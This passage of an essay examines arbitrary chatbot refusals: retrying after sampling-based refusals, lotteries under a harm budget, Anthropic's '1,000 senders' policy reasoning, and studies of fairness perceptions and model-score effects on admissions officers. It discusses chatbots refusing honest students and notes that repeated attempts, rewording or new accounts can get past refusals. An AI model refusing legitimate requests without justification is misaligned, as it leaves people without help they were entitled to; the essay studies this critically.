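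Unlike the dose, help can also be given in part. If an explanation without the amounts carries half the expected harm, the chatbot can give it to all 1,000 people within the same limit. Mira would get less than she did, but everyone would get some help.

### Asking again

Tom can send the message again. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of refusal, 9% of people would get two refusals in a row, and fewer than 3% would get three. The loss is small for a student who has a minute to spare and knows that repeating a question can work. But someone new to chatbots may take the first refusal to mean that the question was improper, and give up.

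The case for a lottery is also weaker because people can easily ask again. With a 50% chance of refusal and up to four attempts each, about 938 of the 1,000 people would get an answer, far more than the limit of 500. People who intend harm may be more willing to keep trying than people who are curious. The developer could allow each account only one draw, but then Tom's bad luck would be permanent, while a determined attacker could open another account.

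Repeating a question helps only if the decision varies between samples. If Tom's refusal comes from the training seed, he will get it every time he repeats the question, although other wording might work. Most of the refusals that Til Jordan retested on leading models in 2026 were stable across samples. The option to ask again is therefore a good answer to complaints about sampling, but it doesn't help users who get a fixed refusal that nobody can justify.

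### Judging a message by everyone who might send it

A developer can also use statistics about senders without leaving any decision to chance. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. Its example, "What common household chemicals can be combined to make a dangerous gas?", is close to Tom's question. Most senders are probably curious or concerned about safety, the information is easy to find, and it gives little extra help to the few who intend harm. Anthropic concludes that Claude can probably say which chemicals not to combine and why, but should be more hesitant about a request for detailed instructions for making such gases. Tom's question about amounts falls between the two.

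Anthropic says that Claude "could ask" which response would be best for everyone who might plausibly be sending the message, because with so many senders, Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic calls this exercise useful but doesn't make it a binding rule.

Suppose 1,000 people send the same message, and an answer brings one unit of benefit to each honest sender. If one sender is malicious, answering does more good than harm as long as that person would cause less than 999 units of harm. If 600 are malicious but each would cause only half a unit of harm, answering is still better, with 400 units of benefit against 300 of harm. Anthropic likewise says that Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could do harm with them, and may help with others even if most of the users asking have bad intentions.

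This kind of policy answers both of Tom's complaints. It gives the same response to identical messages in the same context, and the chatbot could tell any sender that some of the people who ask this would hurt others and that it can't tell who they are. Randomness wouldn't improve the policy unless the two options were equally good or the answers counted toward a shared limit.

The drawback of this policy is that the chatbot judges each sender by the group. If it refuses, honest students go without an answer because of what strangers might do with it. Anthropic suggests declining in a way that acknowledges the user is probably not malicious. This avoids insulting honest students, but they still don't get the answer.

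This is easier to defend than judging people by race or nationality, because the group consists of everyone who chose to send the same message. It becomes harder to defend if the model narrows the group using other clues, such as spelling mistakes or a user's apparent age. Anthropic lets Claude consider reasons that it can't verify, so Tom might get an answer by mentioning his assignment. Someone who lied about having an assignment might get one too, but Anthropic argues that the liar would then bear part of the responsibility for any harm.

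The exercise doesn't guarantee consistency in practice. When benefit and harm are nearly equal, Mira and Tom could still get different responses if Claude's estimate of who sends the message varies between samples. Anthropic accepts that Claude will sometimes make mistakes in gray areas, and tells it not to act as though it were the last line of defense, because other safeguards exist. Those safeguards can limit the damage from an answer Claude shouldn't have given, but they don't help a student Claude shouldn't have refused.

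### What people think of arbitrary decisions

A survey suggests that people care more about how a developer handles conflicting models than about the conflict itself. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, analyzed responses from 358 US adults. Each person considered one of eight uses of AI, such as detecting tumors, selecting people for tax audits or upgrading airline passengers. Participants rated the system's fairness, learned that a second model agreed with human experts equally often but made different decisions, and rated the system again.

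On average, the ratings didn't change significantly. In an exploratory analysis, participants became slightly less confident that the outcomes would be good and fair, by 0.12 points on a scale from −3 to 3, and slightly more willing to call the use of the system appropriate, by 0.13 points.

Participants then chose between pairs of methods for settling cases on which the two models disagreed. They chose a human expert in 79.5% of the pairs that included that option, and a random choice in 27.9%. They also tended to reject keeping the original model, though they usually preferred it to a random choice.

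Meyer and colleagues point out that for someone who faces the system once, following one of two equally good models is mathematically the same as choosing between them at random. People may value a fixed model because it seems more predictable or accountable. They may also assume that a computer could find the right answer with more work, which makes a lottery look careless. Random choice was more popular for rewards than for punishments, and many participants suggested it themselves for flight upgrades, where seats are scarce.

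These results count against using random choice without explaining it, but they don't refute the arguments for lotteries. The survey didn't ask about chatbots, and no respondent learned that a decision about them had depended on the choice of model. Tom knows this about his own case, so he might be less forgiving than the respondents were.

### Do arbitrary scores change human decisions?

The participants' favorite remedy, a human expert, works only if the expert doesn't simply follow the model. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, using 19,545 applications to a selective US university from the 2022 admissions cycle. They trained two models to predict admission, one on a single earlier year of applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate but gave 73.2% of applicants different scores on a scale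 from 1 to 10.

For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. The officers didn't know which model had produced it. Because neither model was clearly better, the researchers could vary the scores without knowingly giving anyone an inferior assessment. When the models disagreed, the results were as follows:

| Model with the higher score | Applications | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Admitted when officers saw the higher score |
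|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7,166 | 4.20% | 4.48% |
| Model 2 | 7,139 | 3.71% | 4.27% |

Overall, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The effect also didn't grow consistently as the gap between the two scores widened.

Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions. Their data rule out an increase of more than about one percentage point in the admission rate. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point increase would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out an effect that an applicant would care about.

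The experiment also can't show why the effect was small. The officers may have given the scores little weight, or used them but ignored modest differences. They had essays and recommendation letters to consider, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. The experiment didn't test whether two officers would make the same decision about the same application, so the human judgment that replaced the model's arbitrariness may itself have been partly arbitrary.

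A chatbot usually has no one to hand a conversation to, so an arbitrary difference in a filter's score can decide Tom's case directly. A person reviewing blocked messages could correct some of these decisions, but only for users willing to wait.
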